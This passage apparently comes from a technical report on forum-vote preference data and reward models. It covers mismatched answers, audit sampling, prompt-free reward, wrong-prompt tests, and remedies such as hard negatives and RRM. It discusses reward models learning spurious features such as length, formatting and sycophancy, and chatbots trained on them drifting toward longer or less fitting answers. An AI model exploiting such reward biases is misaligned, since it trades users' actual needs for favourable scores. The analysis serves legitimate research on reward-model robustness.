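Averaging these rates would be meaningless because their definitions and units differ. The choice of unit alone can change the result. In the sourdough thread, two of the three replies miss the question, so the rate among comments is 67%. A dataset that keeps only the top-voted answer would keep the joke, so its rate for this thread would be 100%. If the joke and the correct answer swapped votes, the rate among comments would still be 67%, but the dataset would keep the correct answer and its rate would be 0%.

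In preference pairs, it also matters whether the mismatched answer is marked as better or worse. Under the original votes, the answer marked as better is mismatched in all three pairs from the thread. After the swap, it is mismatched in only one pair, the recipe against the joke. The other two pairs correctly mark a mismatched answer as worse than the correct one, so they are good training data. An audit of preference data should report separate mismatch rates for the answers marked as better and those marked as worse.

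The rate of mismatches among all answers sets an upper limit on the rate among top answers, because each mismatched answer can be at the top of only one thread. If a share *m* of all answers is mismatched and threads have *k* answers on average, then at most *k* × *m* of the threads can have a mismatched answer at the top. Rosset and colleagues' Stack Exchange data had about 3.4 answers per question. If 5% of those answers were mismatched, the rate among top answers could be anything from 0% to 17%. Qatar Living had six comments per thread and 41% of them were bad, so the limit is above 100% and doesn't narrow the range.

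None of these studies reports how often *highly voted* answers miss their questions, which is the figure a developer would most like to know. The Qatar Living data doesn't record votes. Fabbri and colleagues excluded answers with negative scores but didn't break down their results by score. The nearest substitute is the 10% figure from ELI5, but that dataset's vote threshold is very low.

### How to audit a training set

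Developers can get a rough estimate from a modest random sample of their own data instead of relying on rates from other people's. For example, an auditor could draw 400 question-answer pairs from a training set and have two judges read them. The judges should see each pair exactly as the dataset stores it, without consulting the forum page, or they will overlook mismatches that the processing created. They also shouldn't see the votes, which might sway them.

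If the judges find 20 mismatched pairs, the estimated rate is 5%. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which for a rate *p* in a sample of *n* runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 400, this gives about 3.3% to 7.6%. In a dataset of a million pairs, there could be as few as 33,000 mismatched pairs or as many as 76,000.

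The interval allows for the luck of the draw but not for mistakes by the judges, which matter more the rarer mismatches are. Suppose the judges catch 80% of the mismatched pairs and wrongly reject 3% of the pairs that fit. If the true rate is *t*, the rate they report will be

0.8t + 0.03(1 − t)

Setting this to 5% gives a true rate of only about 2.6%. About 12 of the 20 pairs the judges rejected would be fine. Given how often judges disagreed in the published studies, an error rate of 3% isn't pessimistic. An auditor can estimate this error rate by mixing in pairs with known labels, much as the 2016 organizers did with hidden test comments, or by having someone else reread every rejected pair.

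A single rate for a whole dataset can also hide large differences between sites and between vote levels. To find these, the auditor could draw 100 pairs from each of four groups. The results below are invented and add up to the same 20 mismatches.

| Group | Mismatched, out of 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, top answer in thread | 9 | 4.8% to 16.2% |
| Reddit, other answers | 6 | 2.8% to 12.5% |
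| Stack Exchange, top answer in thread | 1 | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| Stack Exchange, other answers | 4 | 1.6% to 9.8% |

These results would give the auditor reason to worry about Reddit's top answers, but a developer who trains only on Stack Exchange's top answers could probably use them unfiltered. The difference between 9 and 1 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 9 and 6 could easily be, so the audit wouldn't show that votes make the problem worse on Reddit.

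Grouping answers by their rank in the thread avoids the problem that 30 votes mean different things on different sites. But it puts a top answer with 2 votes in the same group as one with 2,000, so a larger audit should also split the top answers by net votes, with separate bands for each site.

When samples of equal size come from groups of different sizes, each group's rate has to be weighted by its share of the dataset. Suppose that lower-ranked Stack Exchange answers make up 70% of the dataset, top Stack Exchange answers 20%, lower-ranked Reddit answers 8% and top Reddit answers 2%. The rate for the whole dataset is then 0.70 × 4% + 0.20 × 1% + 0.08 × 6% + 0.02 × 9%, or about 3.7%, rather than the unweighted average of 5%. A simple random sample of 400 pairs wouldn't need weighting, but it would include only about eight top Reddit answers, far too few to reveal a problem there.

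Even 100 pairs per group is a fairly small sample. If the judges find no mismatches among 100 pairs, the true rate could still be about 3%. To estimate a rate near 5% to within two percentage points, an auditor needs about 460 pairs per group, or roughly 1,800 for four groups.

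## Why a reward model trained on votes can ignore the question

If votes mark the worse answer as better in 10% of a dataset's preference pairs, the harm depends on where those errors fall. Random errors shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores, while errors that favor one kind of answer train it to score that kind higher. Even if every label is correct, the Bradley-Terry loss allows a reward model to score answers without using the questions.

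### What wrong labels teach

Take two answers, A and B, and suppose 90% of people would prefer A. If random errors flip a share *e* of the labels, A wins in a share

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

of them, where *p* is the true preference. With *p* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.1, this gives 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so a reward model that fits the labels learns 82% instead of 90%. The score gap that produces a probability *p* is ln(p / (1 − p)), so the gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.52.

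A still comes out ahead. As long as errors flip fewer than half the labels, they pull every preference toward 50% but never past it. Even at *e* = 0.3, the model would learn that 66% of people prefer A. The errors do weaken the signal, so if two answers are nearly equal in quality, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many labels to find out which is better, or 1.6 times as many when *e* is 0.1. Loss functions that correct for a known error rate can undo the pull toward 50%.

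Errors in votes are unlikely to be this random. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs set a joke against a correct answer, the joke wins the vote in 80 of those, and the other 900 labels are right. The overall error rate is only 8%, lower than in the random case, but every error favors a joke. A reward model that can recognize jokes will learn that they beat correct answers 80% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39 in favor of jokes. More data of the same kind would only strengthen this preference.

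*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) discusses three features that reward models pick up in this way: length, formatting and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Length is the clearest case. People who choose the more informative answer usually choose the longer one as a result, so a reward model can learn to reward length instead of information.

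In the sourdough thread, a reward model can learn to favor jokes because the joke is recognizable from its wording. Nothing in the recipe's wording shows that it doesn't answer the question, so when it gets more votes than the correct two-sentence answer, the model learns to score detailed, well-organized instructions above short replies. Such instructions are the better answer to many cooking questions, so other threads will reinforce this preference.

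### How the loss can fall without the question

Now suppose every label is right. Under the question about saving a smelly starter, the advice to feed it ranks above "Throw it out". Under "How do I make a sourdough starter?", the detailed recipe ranks above "Mix flour and water and wait". A reward model that never uses the question could give both good answers 2 points and both poor ones 0. Each gap is 2, so the loss is about 0.13 per pair.

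A second model could give the same scores but take 5 points off any answer that doesn't address the question. All four replies address the questions they were posted under, so the second model gives them the same scores as the first and has the same loss, 0.13. Nothing in the training data favors one model over the other. They differ only when they compare the feeding advice with the recipe under the question about saving a starter. The first model scores the two replies equally, while the second gives the feeding advice 2 points and the recipe −3, so it prefers the feeding advice with a probability of 99%.

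No pair drawn from a single thread makes that comparison, which is the gap in vote data that Rosset and colleagues pointed out.

Training would push a reward model to use the question if the same two answers appeared under different questions with opposite labels. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that this seldom happens, because there are far more possible answers than any dataset contains, so most pairs of answers appear only once. But features of answers, such as length, do recur across pairs. A long answer may beat a short one under "How does fermentation work?" and lose to one under "What temperature does water boil at?", and a model that uses the question can fit both labels more easily.

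Reward models also usually start as language models, which have already learned a lot about which answers follow which questions. The loss therefore allows a reward model to ignore the question but doesn't force it to. Tests are needed to show whether real reward models do this.

### Prompt-free and prompt-related reward

Mao and colleagues split a reward model's score into two parts:

r(q, A) = r_related(q, A) + r_free(A)

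The *prompt-free reward* is the part of the reward that depends only on the answer. The rest, the *prompt-related reward*, also depends on the question. A model that completely ignores questions has only the prompt-free part.

Averaging an answer's scores under many questions can give a meaningless measure of the prompt-free part, because scores under different questions may be on different scales. Mao and colleagues show this with an extreme example. Answer A scores 1,000,000 under one question in a thousand and 0 under the others. Answer B scores 0 under that one question and 1 under the others. A's average is 1,000 and B's is about 1, yet B scores higher under 99.9% of questions.

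They average probabilities of winning instead, which always run from 0 to 1. Write g(q) for the score gap between two answers under question *q*, and σ for the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a gap into a probability. The prompt-free gap is the number *d* for which

average over questions of σ(g(q) − d) = 1/2

Subtracting *d* from every gap removes any overall advantage either answer has, so any remaining preference must come from the question. Suppose the gaps under three equally weighted questions are 3, 1 and −1. Then *d* is 1, because subtracting 1 leaves gaps of 2, 0 and −2, which give probabilities of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12, and these average 0.50. The computer finds *d* by repeatedly halving its possible range, without a second reward model.

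The result depends on which questions are averaged and how much weight each one gets. Ideally, a question's weight would reflect how likely it was to produce these two answers. That likelihood is unknown for forum posts, so Mao and colleagues give the original question a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among randomly drawn questions. If the original question had all the weight, the whole gap would count as prompt-free. Mao and colleagues don't use the prompt-related part as a separate score, because real reward models may not simply add the two parts together.

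Researchers took QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model that does well on standard benchmarks, and two of the datasets used to train it. For each preference pair, they replaced the question with others from the same dataset and scored both answers again. The gaps between the two scores stayed centered around their original values. On those pairs, the model seems to have scored one answer above the other mostly for reasons unrelated to the question. But the researchers tested only one model, and both answers in each pair had been written for the original question.

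### Training first on pairs with small prompt-free gaps

Mao and colleagues also propose changing the order of training as a remedy. Before each update, they calculate the prompt-free gap for each sampled pair, which is positive when it favors the answer marked as better. They train on the pairs with small or negative gaps and return the rest to the pool, where each can be sampled again a limited number of times. They adjust the cutoff as the model changes.

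If the model already prefers the winning answer under almost any question, another update on that pair would mostly strengthen a preference that ignores the question. If the prompt-free gap is negative, meaning the model prefers the losing answer when the question is left out, the model can improve either by weakening that preference or by learning why this question calls for the winning answer.

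To test the idea, they built a version of Stanford's Reddit dataset, SHP, in which the longer comment won in 80% of pairs. A small reward model trained on it in the usual way quickly learned to score longer comments higher. It scored 50.6% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks two answers to the same prompt as people did. With the new training order, it scored 55.8%.

Mao and colleagues made a second version of SHP in which the preferred answer depended directly on the question. For half of the pairs, they added a copy in which the question asked for the shortest or longest possible answer and the label was reversed. Ordinary training scored 46.4%, while the new order scored 51.6%, nearly matching the 52.0% from training on the original pairs alone.

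They then used larger models and unaltered data. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench. RRM is a competing method that adds answers from other questions to the training data.

| Training data | Base model | Ordinary training | RRM | Small prompt-free gaps first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 pairs from mixed sources | Llama 3 8B | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| 300,000 pairs from mixed sources | Mistral 7B | 66% | 70% | 75% |
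| SHP (Reddit votes) | Llama 3 8B | 63% | 67% | 72% |
| SHP (Reddit votes) | Mistral 7B | 55% | 58% | 64% |

The gains also appeared in a chatbot's answers. When the Llama model trained on Reddit votes picked the best of 32 answers to each prompt, the chosen answers had a length-adjusted win rate of 44.7% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, compared with 35.8% for ordinary training and 41.1% for RRM.

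These improvements are large for a change that needs no new labels, and it is encouraging that they hold for forum votes. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better use of the question, because RewardBench compares answers to the same prompt, and a model could gain accuracy there just by giving less weight to length. On the benchmark's harder chat comparisons, the Llama model trained on SHP rose from 39% to 46%, which is still worse than guessing.

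The method also relies on correct labels, which is a concern for forum data. If a reward model has sensibly learned to dislike jokes, a pair in which votes favor a joke will have a negative prompt-free gap, so the method will select it for training. Mao and colleagues didn't measure how many of the pairs they trained on first were mislabeled, but on a forum with many popular jokes, mislabeled pairs could undo part of the benefit.

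### Tests that change or remove the question

A developer who worries about tangential answers needs to know whether a reward model prefers an answer that fits the question to a good one that doesn't. The QRM-Llama3-8B comparison doesn't show this, because both answers were out of place. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen et al., 2023) introduces a benchmark for this called Contrast Instructions. It automatically finds pairs of similar instructions with different responses in existing datasets, and checks whether a reward model ranks the responses correctly for each instruction. A question about saving a starter and one about making a starter would be a suitable pair.

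People ranked the responses correctly in about 80% of cases, and a standard reward model built on LLaMA-7B did much worse. People scored below 100% partly because an answer to one question sometimes fits a similar one, as the judgements from Qatar Living and Yahoo Answers showed. Shen and colleagues also found that chatbots trained with less consistent reward models were more likely to give inaccurate or less useful answers.

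*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) applies similar tests to reward models that score the steps of mathematical solutions. The tests cut the question short, replace its numbers with random ones, or pair the solution with the wrong question. The paper concludes that the models recognize whether a solution is consistent, not whether it follows from the problem.

Removing a question and replacing it with another are different tests, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. A solution that starts "Let the train's speed be 60 km/h" repeats part of the problem, so a grader who can't see the question can still check much of the working. If the grader sees a question that gives a speed of 80 km/h, they can notice the contradiction. A reward model's scores may therefore barely change when the question is removed but still change when it is replaced with the wrong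 one.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) reports the broadest recent results, from a *wrong-prompt test* on seven open reward models. The test scores an answer under a question it was not written for, to see whether its score falls. The prompts and answers came from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored each answer under its own prompt and under four others picked at random, and separately under three prompts that a language model had written to be related but ask for something else. The table gives the drops in standard deviations of each model's ordinary scores, so a drop of 1 is about the typical distance between a score and the average.

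| Reward model | Own prompt beat all four random ones | Drop under a random prompt | Drop under a related task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | 99% | 3.65 | 1.90 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 98% | 3.60 | 2.55 |
| DPA Mistral 7B | 94% | 3.37 | 1.77 |
| URM 8B | 99% | 3.25 | 2.16 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 99% | 3.16 | 2.16 |
| Skywork V2 0.6B | 99% | 2.77 | 1.75 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 88% | 1.09 | 1.08 |

A model that ignored the prompt would succeed 20% of the time, so none of these seven ignores it. For six of them, the drop is clearly smaller when the wrong prompt is a related task, which resembles the case of a tangential answer. Tulu 3 is the exception, with a small drop in both cases. It also has the lowest accuracy of the six larger models on RewardBench's harder chat comparisons, at 56%.

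Rewording can't explain the drops, because paraphrasing the original prompt moved scores by only 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations. But the results were sensitive to formatting. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski left out the marker that ends a message, URM's drop under a random prompt shrank from 3.25 to 0.28. A developer who left it out by accident might conclude that the model ignores questions.

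Wrong prompts that overlap with the original are even harder to detect. When the researchers substituted a sub-question of the original, the six larger models ranked the original higher in only 69% to 79% of cases. Some of the remaining cases may not be errors, since an answer to a whole question also answers part of it. When the substitute was a broader question that the answer only partly covered, the original ranked higher 90% to 95% of the time.

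They also trained small reward models with the plain Bradley-Terry loss on 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs, none of which included an answer to another prompt. The models with 0.6 billion parameters still scored an answer higher with its own prompt than with any of four random prompts in 91% of cases, and those with 1.7 billion did so in 95%. So a reward model can learn to give badly mismatched answers lower scores even when its preference data contains none, presumably because of what the underlying language model had already learned.

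This weakens the case that missing examples make reward models ignore the question altogether. It is weaker evidence about forum data, because these labels came from people rating helpfulness. A model trained on votes lacks the same examples, and its labels often reward something other than helpfulness.

### Why a score can fall while the gap stays the same

The drops under wrong prompts are in the scores of single answers, so they are compatible with Mao and colleagues' finding that the gaps between two answers' scores stayed the same.

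Suppose a reward model scores two answers 3.0 and 1.0 under their own question, and −0.5 and −2.5 under an unrelated one. Both scores fall by 3.5, so the model clearly responds to the mismatch. The gap between them stays at 2.0, because both answers were written for the same question and lost the same amount when it changed. A wrong-prompt test would therefore show a large drop that a test of gaps would not detect.

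Both results could be true of one model, but the gap probably varies between models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how closely the difference between two answers' scores followed the difference between their human ratings. When they scored the answers under random prompts, this relationship weakened by about two thirds or more in five of the six larger models, but by only about a quarter in Tulu 3. They scored each answer under its own random draw of prompts, so their test differs from Mao and colleagues' test. Still, the results suggest that QRM-Llama3-8B may not be typical.

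Passing a wrong-prompt test doesn't guarantee that a reward model will choose the right answer either. Here are invented scores for the two sourdough replies under two questions:

| | "Can I save my starter?" | "How do I make a starter?" |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding advice | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Recipe | 2.0 | 3.5 |

Each reply scores higher under its own question, so the model passes the test on both. But under "Can I save my starter?" it still scores the recipe 0.5 points above the feeding advice. Averaged over the two questions, the recipe leads by 2.5 points, which is its prompt-free advantage. The starter question reduces that lead by 2 points, too little to put the feeding advice ahead. This reward model uses the question, but its bias toward detailed recipes has a larger effect on the scores here.

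The most realistic way for a reward model trained on votes to fail may be by strongly preferring one reply to another for reasons unrelated to the question. Drops under random prompts can't rule this out, because they don't measure how strong that preference is. Contrast Instructions tests for it directly by putting both replies under the same question.

### Comparing scores across questions

The Bradley-Terry loss has another blind spot, which affects developers who use reward scores to filter a whole dataset. It ignores any constant added to both scores in a pair, and that constant can be different for every question. Let c(q) be any number that depends only on the question, and define new scores

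r′(q, A) = r(q, A) + c(q)

The gap between two answers to the same question is then

r′(q, A) − r′(q, B) = r(q, A) + c(q) − r(q, B) − c(q) = r(q, A) − r(q, B)

The total loss is therefore the same for *r* and r′. A reward model could add 5 points to every answer about sourdough and subtract 40 from every answer about cast iron, and training would never correct it. Its ranking within each thread would stay the same, but a developer who kept the highest-scoring 30% of all answers would keep plenty about sourdough and perhaps none about cast iron.

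These constants could also distort a wrong-prompt test, since it compares scores under different questions. To check, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every answer with the same polite stock reply. The original prompt then beat the four random ones in only 19% to 21% of cases, as expected by chance, so the large drops in the main test came from the fit between prompt and answer. For two of the models, however, the original prompt still beat all three related tasks in 43% and 47% of cases, against 25% by chance, so part of their penalty for related tasks does not depend on the answer.

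Most of *Poolwise* is about what these constants do when developers select data. The researchers took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, an earlier dataset with four rated answers per prompt, and had six reward models each choose the best 30% of all the answers. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, the chosen answers averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random choice and 3.73 for a perfect one. So the raw scores were quite useful across prompts, even though the Bradley-Terry loss does nothing to make them comparable. (Three of the six models had learned from ratings of single answers, which do constrain the constants.)

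To remove the constants, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated 12 extra answers to each prompt and subtracted their average score from the scores of the original four. This did not change any ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the average helpfulness of the chosen answers for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Two Claude models acting as judges also chose worse answers after the same adjustment.

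Some HelpSteer prompts have better answers than others, and the raw scores partly reflected this. Subtracting each prompt's average removed that information along with any arbitrary constant. The adjustment replaced answers whose ratings averaged 3.15 to 3.31 with answers whose ratings averaged 2.65 to 2.92.

However, raw scores aren't always safe to compare across prompts or datasets. In HelpSteer2, human ratings hardly vary between prompts after accounting for differences between answers to the same prompt, but 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores is between prompts. Fixed cutoffs also transfer badly between datasets. For five of the six models, a cutoff that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% in HelpSteer2.

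A better solution is to teach the model how average ratings differ between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model on the same HelpSteer answers. One learned the correct average rating for each prompt, another learned averages that had been shuffled among the prompts, and the third learned only the differences between answers to the same prompt. On new prompts, the top 30% chosen by the first version had an average rating of 3.35, compared with 3.23 for each of the others. But the third version was slightly better than the others at ranking answers within a prompt, with 76.1% accuracy compared with 75.3% for the first. Because ordinary benchmarks test ranking within a prompt, a developer who relied on one would pick the wrong version for filtering.

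It is still unclear whether better selection leads to a better chatbot. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained one model on data selected with raw scores and another on data selected with adjusted scores. Neither clearly beat the other or the model they started from. The automated judges' verdicts often changed with the order of the answers, so the experiment couldn't show that the two models were equally good either.

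Forum votes would be a poor source of averages for the successful method. On Reddit, about 49% of the variation in the logarithm of comment votes comes from differences between posts, or 39% after correcting for each post's exposure. A joke under a popular post can get more votes than the best answer under an obscure one. The reward models' average scores for a post's comments also correlated only weakly with the comments' average votes (0.08 to 0.24, compared with 0.40 to 0.58 for the ratings in HelpSteer). Training a reward model to predict each thread's average votes would probably teach it which posts are popular.

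## Training reward models to check that an answer fits

A developer can supply the comparison that forum threads lack by taking an answer from another thread, placing it under the question and marking it as worse. In the sourdough example, the new pair puts the feeding advice and the recipe under "Can I save my starter?", with the feeding advice marked as better. A reward model that ignores questions and gives both replies 2 points has a loss of 0.69 on this pair, the same as guessing. One that takes 5 points off any answer that doesn't fit its question has a loss of 0.007. On pairs from single threads, the two models had identical losses.

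When a developer creates a mismatched pair by taking an answer from another question, the choice of answer strongly affects what the reward model learns. A reply about cast iron is easy to reject under a question about sourdough, so it teaches the model little about how to recognize tangential answers.

### Popular answers to neighboring questions

Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran the most direct experiment on forum votes. They took 905,000 Stack Exchange posts in which at least one answer had 30% more upvotes than another. They trained a small reward model, with about 220 million parameters, on the votes alone. They then trained a second version on both the votes and *hard negatives*, which are wrong examples chosen to look right. In this case, the hard negatives were well-rated answers to similar questions.

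To find these answers, the researchers converted each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for questions on similar subjects, and looked up the 10 nearest questions. They set a similarity limit by hand to exclude paraphrases, since an answer to a reworded copy of a question would be correct. The 10 neighbors had about 40 answers in total. During training, the researchers drew negatives from this pool in proportion to upvotes, so an answer with 90 votes was 18 times as likely to be drawn as one with 5.

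Drawing by votes keeps the model from relying on style or length. Most forum answers have few votes, so an even draw would mostly produce obscure replies, and a model could learn to reject them for being short or badly laid out. Popular answers to other questions have the same length, polish and links as the answers that win under this one. The recipe wins under "How do I make a starter?" and loses under "Can I save my starter?", so its weights and day-by-day schedule count for it in one pair and against it in the other. If a model gives the recipe a fixed lead of *d* points over the feeding advice, whatever the question, its Bradley-Terry loss on the two pairs together is

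ln(1 + e^(−d)) + ln(1 + e^d)

This is smallest when *d* is 0, which amounts to guessing. The model can only do better by using the question.

Rosset and colleagues used a different loss, but the same reasoning applies. Their loss is zero once the higher-ranked answer leads by a set margin. For pairs ranked by votes, the margin is the base-10 logarithm of the vote ratio, so an answer with ten times as many votes has to lead by 1 point. Unlike the plain Bradley-Terry loss, this loss depends on the size of the vote gap, which is a drawback for the sourdough joke. With 90 votes against 4, the joke would have to beat the correct answer by 1.35 points.

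### Finding one answer among forty-four

The researchers tested the models on 5,500 Stack Exchange posts held out of training. For each question, a model ranked the real answers, 3.6 on average, together with about 40 answers to similar questions. The metric was the *mean reciprocal rank* of the top-voted answer. A question scores 1 if the model ranks that answer first, 1/2 if second, and 1/10 if tenth. The final score is the average over all questions, multiplied by 100.

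With 44 candidates in random order, the top-voted answer is equally likely to land in any position, so the expected score is

100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/44) / 44

The sum in brackets is about 4.37, so chance gives about 10. Chance is slightly lower on the three subreddits in the table, which had a few more candidates.

| Ranking method | Stack Exchange | ELI5 | r/Science | r/History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
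| Answer length | 15.0 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 15.0 |
| StackLLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 26.8 | 8.3 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| Votes only, 220 million | 31.2 | 11.1 | 14.8 | 24.0 |
| Votes and hard negatives, 220 million | 64.3 | 54.5 | 53.2 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4, shown all answers at once | 45.5 | 39.6 | 35.1 | 37.8 |

StackLLaMA, the reward model from Hugging Face's Stack Exchange demonstration, did slightly worse than the votes-only version of Rosset and colleagues' model, although it is about 30 times larger and was trained on data from the same site. Adding hard negatives doubled their model's score on Stack Exchange and raised it even more on Reddit, which was not in the training data, so what the model learned about fit carried over to a site whose users have different habits.

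Most of the gain probably comes from rejecting answers to other questions. A model that rejected all of them but ranked the real answers at random would score 61 on a thread with three real answers and 52 on one with four.

The score of 31.2 is better than it looks, however, because a list with 40 wrong answers gives a model 40 chances to make a mistake. If the model ranks the right answer higher in 90% of two-way comparisons and its mistakes are independent, about four wrong answers will still rank above the right one, and the expected score is only about 24. Real mistakes cluster on difficult questions, so the conversion is rough, but a votes-only model could score 31.2 while using the question quite well. This would fit the results in *Poolwise*, where small reward models trained without cross-question pairs usually detected a random wrong prompt.

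### Limits of the neighboring-question experiment

The test negatives came from the same procedure as the training negatives, which favors the model that trained on them. The improvement was smaller on tests built in other ways. In one, based on a collection of search queries called MS MARCO, the models had to find the relevant passage among about 1,000 returned by a keyword search. The score rose from 3.9 to 16.1, still below the keyword search's own ranking, which scored 18.4. On pairs of answers from WebGPT, a model that answers questions with the help of a web browser, agreement with human preferences rose from 51.1% to 55.7%.

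Some of the training labels are also doubtful. Rosset and colleagues asked annotators to compare the top-voted answer with an answer to a related question. Across 422 pairs, the annotators preferred the top-voted answer only 73.9% of the time. They therefore disagreed with about a quarter of the labels, more than the one in ten to one in seven expected from the Qatar Living and Yahoo judgements. They could not declare a tie and had to weigh usefulness and thoroughness as well as relevance, so some may have chosen a polished reply over one that fit the question. GPT-4, given the same instructions, preferred the top-voted answer 93.1% of the time.

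The least encouraging result came from human preferences the researchers collected between language models' answers to 500 difficult research questions. The votes-only model matched the majority preference in 38.3% of cases, which is worse than guessing, and adding hard negatives lowered this to 34.2%. Between GPT-4 and ChatGPT, people preferred GPT-4 94% of the time, but the votes-only model matched their preferences in 28% of cases and the model with hard negatives in 16%.

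Both models had trained only on answers by people, and the researchers attribute some of the poor scores to differences in style. Both answers in each pair also tried to address the same question, so practice at rejecting answers to other questions would help little. Agreement with the judges rose to 56.5% when the training data included ChatGPT answers that cited search results. It reached 66.8%, compared with 65.4% for GPT-4, after the researchers added more pairs, including some with corrupted facts and some with answers that merged the two best replies in a thread. Hard negatives can teach a model to check that an answer fits the question, but a developer who wants to grade a chatbot's answers will need other training pairs as well.

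Rosset and colleagues did not use their reward model to train a chatbot, so they don't report whether doing so would make a chatbot's answers fit the questions better.

### Benchmarks with polished answers to the wrong prompt

LLMBar, a benchmark from 2023, tests for tangential answers more directly than most. Each item has one prompt and two answers, and the better answer is clear enough that people can agree on it. In two of its subsets, a weaker language model answers the prompt and a stronger one answers a similar prompt. The stronger model's answer is usually more detailed and better written, but it answers the wrong question. The similar prompt comes from an existing dataset in the Neighbor subset and is written by GPT-4 in the GPTInst subset. The sourdough thread would make a good item, with the two-sentence feeding advice as the correct choice and the more polished recipe as the incorrect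 one.

Neighbor and GPTInst make up a little over half of LLMBar. In the remaining adversarial subsets, the bad answers come from GPT-4 or from people who wrote them to look good while departing from the instruction. Another subset, Natural, contains ordinary comparisons.

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, tested several language models as judges on LLMBar. GPT-3.5 chose correctly on 80.5% of Natural items but only 20.1% of Neighbor items and 28.8% of GPTInst items, so on Neighbor and GPTInst it usually preferred a polished answer written for the wrong prompt. GPT-4o scored 79.1% and 86.4% on those two subsets.

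RewardBench takes most of its "Chat Hard" category from LLMBar. Its other categories cover ordinary chat, safety, and reasoning, which includes mathematics and code. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to whether a model checks that an answer fits its question, since better judgements about code can also raise it. The Chat Hard score is more informative, but the wrong answer in that category tends to be the more polished one, so a model could gain points by scoring polished answers lower. Contrast Instructions prevents this by testing the same two answers under both of their questions.

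### Borrowing answers at random

A simpler way to create cross-question pairs is to take the wrong answer from a random prompt. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried this in *A Long Way to Go*, a study of why training with reward models makes chatbots' answers longer. One of their three datasets consisted of 100,000 Stack Exchange pairs ranked by upvotes.

They started from a result about answer length. They trained one chatbot with a reward model in the usual way and another with a reward that depended only on how close an answer was to a target length. On the Stack Exchange questions, simulated judges preferred the first chatbot to the untrained original 58% of the time, and the second 59% of the time. The judges were language models, which may be biased toward long answers. Even so, a reward that ignored the question and the answer's content did as well as one learned from votes.

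Singhal and colleagues then compared three changes to the reward model's training.

| Training on Stack Exchange votes | Agreement with held-out votes | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.0% | 0.55 |
| Equal numbers of longer and shorter winners | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| Removal of pairs that mislead or add little, judged by confidence during training | 59.5% | 0.31 |
| Random pairing | 72.6% | 0.37 |

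Random pairing was the only change that weakened the link between reward and length without reducing accuracy. A borrowed answer is about as likely to be longer than the correct one as it is to be shorter, so length can't help the model with those pairs. The same pattern held on the other two datasets. But accuracy here means agreement with votes in the same thread, so the result doesn't show how much better the model became at rejecting answers to other questions.

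Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, turned the idea into a fuller method. RRM stands for robust reward model, and the method is the one that Mao and colleagues used for comparison. It works as follows:

1. Start with a preference dataset in which each record has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one.
2. Shuffle the dataset twice, so that each record gets two random partners. Its prompt now has two answers of its own and four borrowed ones.
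3. Pair each of its own answers with each borrowed answer, and mark its own as better. This gives eight new pairs.
4. Pair the four borrowed answers with one another, and label each pair a tie. This gives six more.
5. Run an ordinary reward model on a random half of the new pairs, and keep those where its predicted probability is at least 0.2 away from the label.

The last step removes the many pairs that are too easy to be useful. Liu and colleagues started with about 700,000 pairs and ended up with 2.4 million. The original data came from several collections, including 93,301 pairs from SHP, Stanford's Reddit dataset.

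The tie labels penalize the reward model for scoring two borrowed answers differently, since neither has anything to do with the prompt. But when Liu and colleagues left the ties out, one measure of the resulting chatbot's quality fell slightly and another rose slightly, so most of the benefit seems to come from marking borrowed answers as worse than answers to the prompt.

With a 9-billion-parameter model, RRM raised the RewardBench average from 80.6% to 84.2%. When each reward model picked the best of eight chatbot answers, RRM's choices had a length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 of 47.7%, compared with 36.9% for ordinary training. RRM's choices averaged 1,770 characters instead of 3,072. In another experiment, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the winning answers in the training data. The ordinary model learned to favor answers with this useless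 phrase, and RRM did so less.

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) later reran RRM on a random tenth of the same dataset. They had to adapt it because their model scores one answer at a time, while Liu and colleagues' model reads both together.

| RewardBench category | Original: ordinary | Original: RRM | Rerun: ordinary | Rerun: RRM |
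|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% | 96.4% | 97.2% |
| Chat Hard | 51.5% | 65.6% | 63.4% | 68.0% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% | 89.7% | 81.0% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% | 82.9% | 91.4% |

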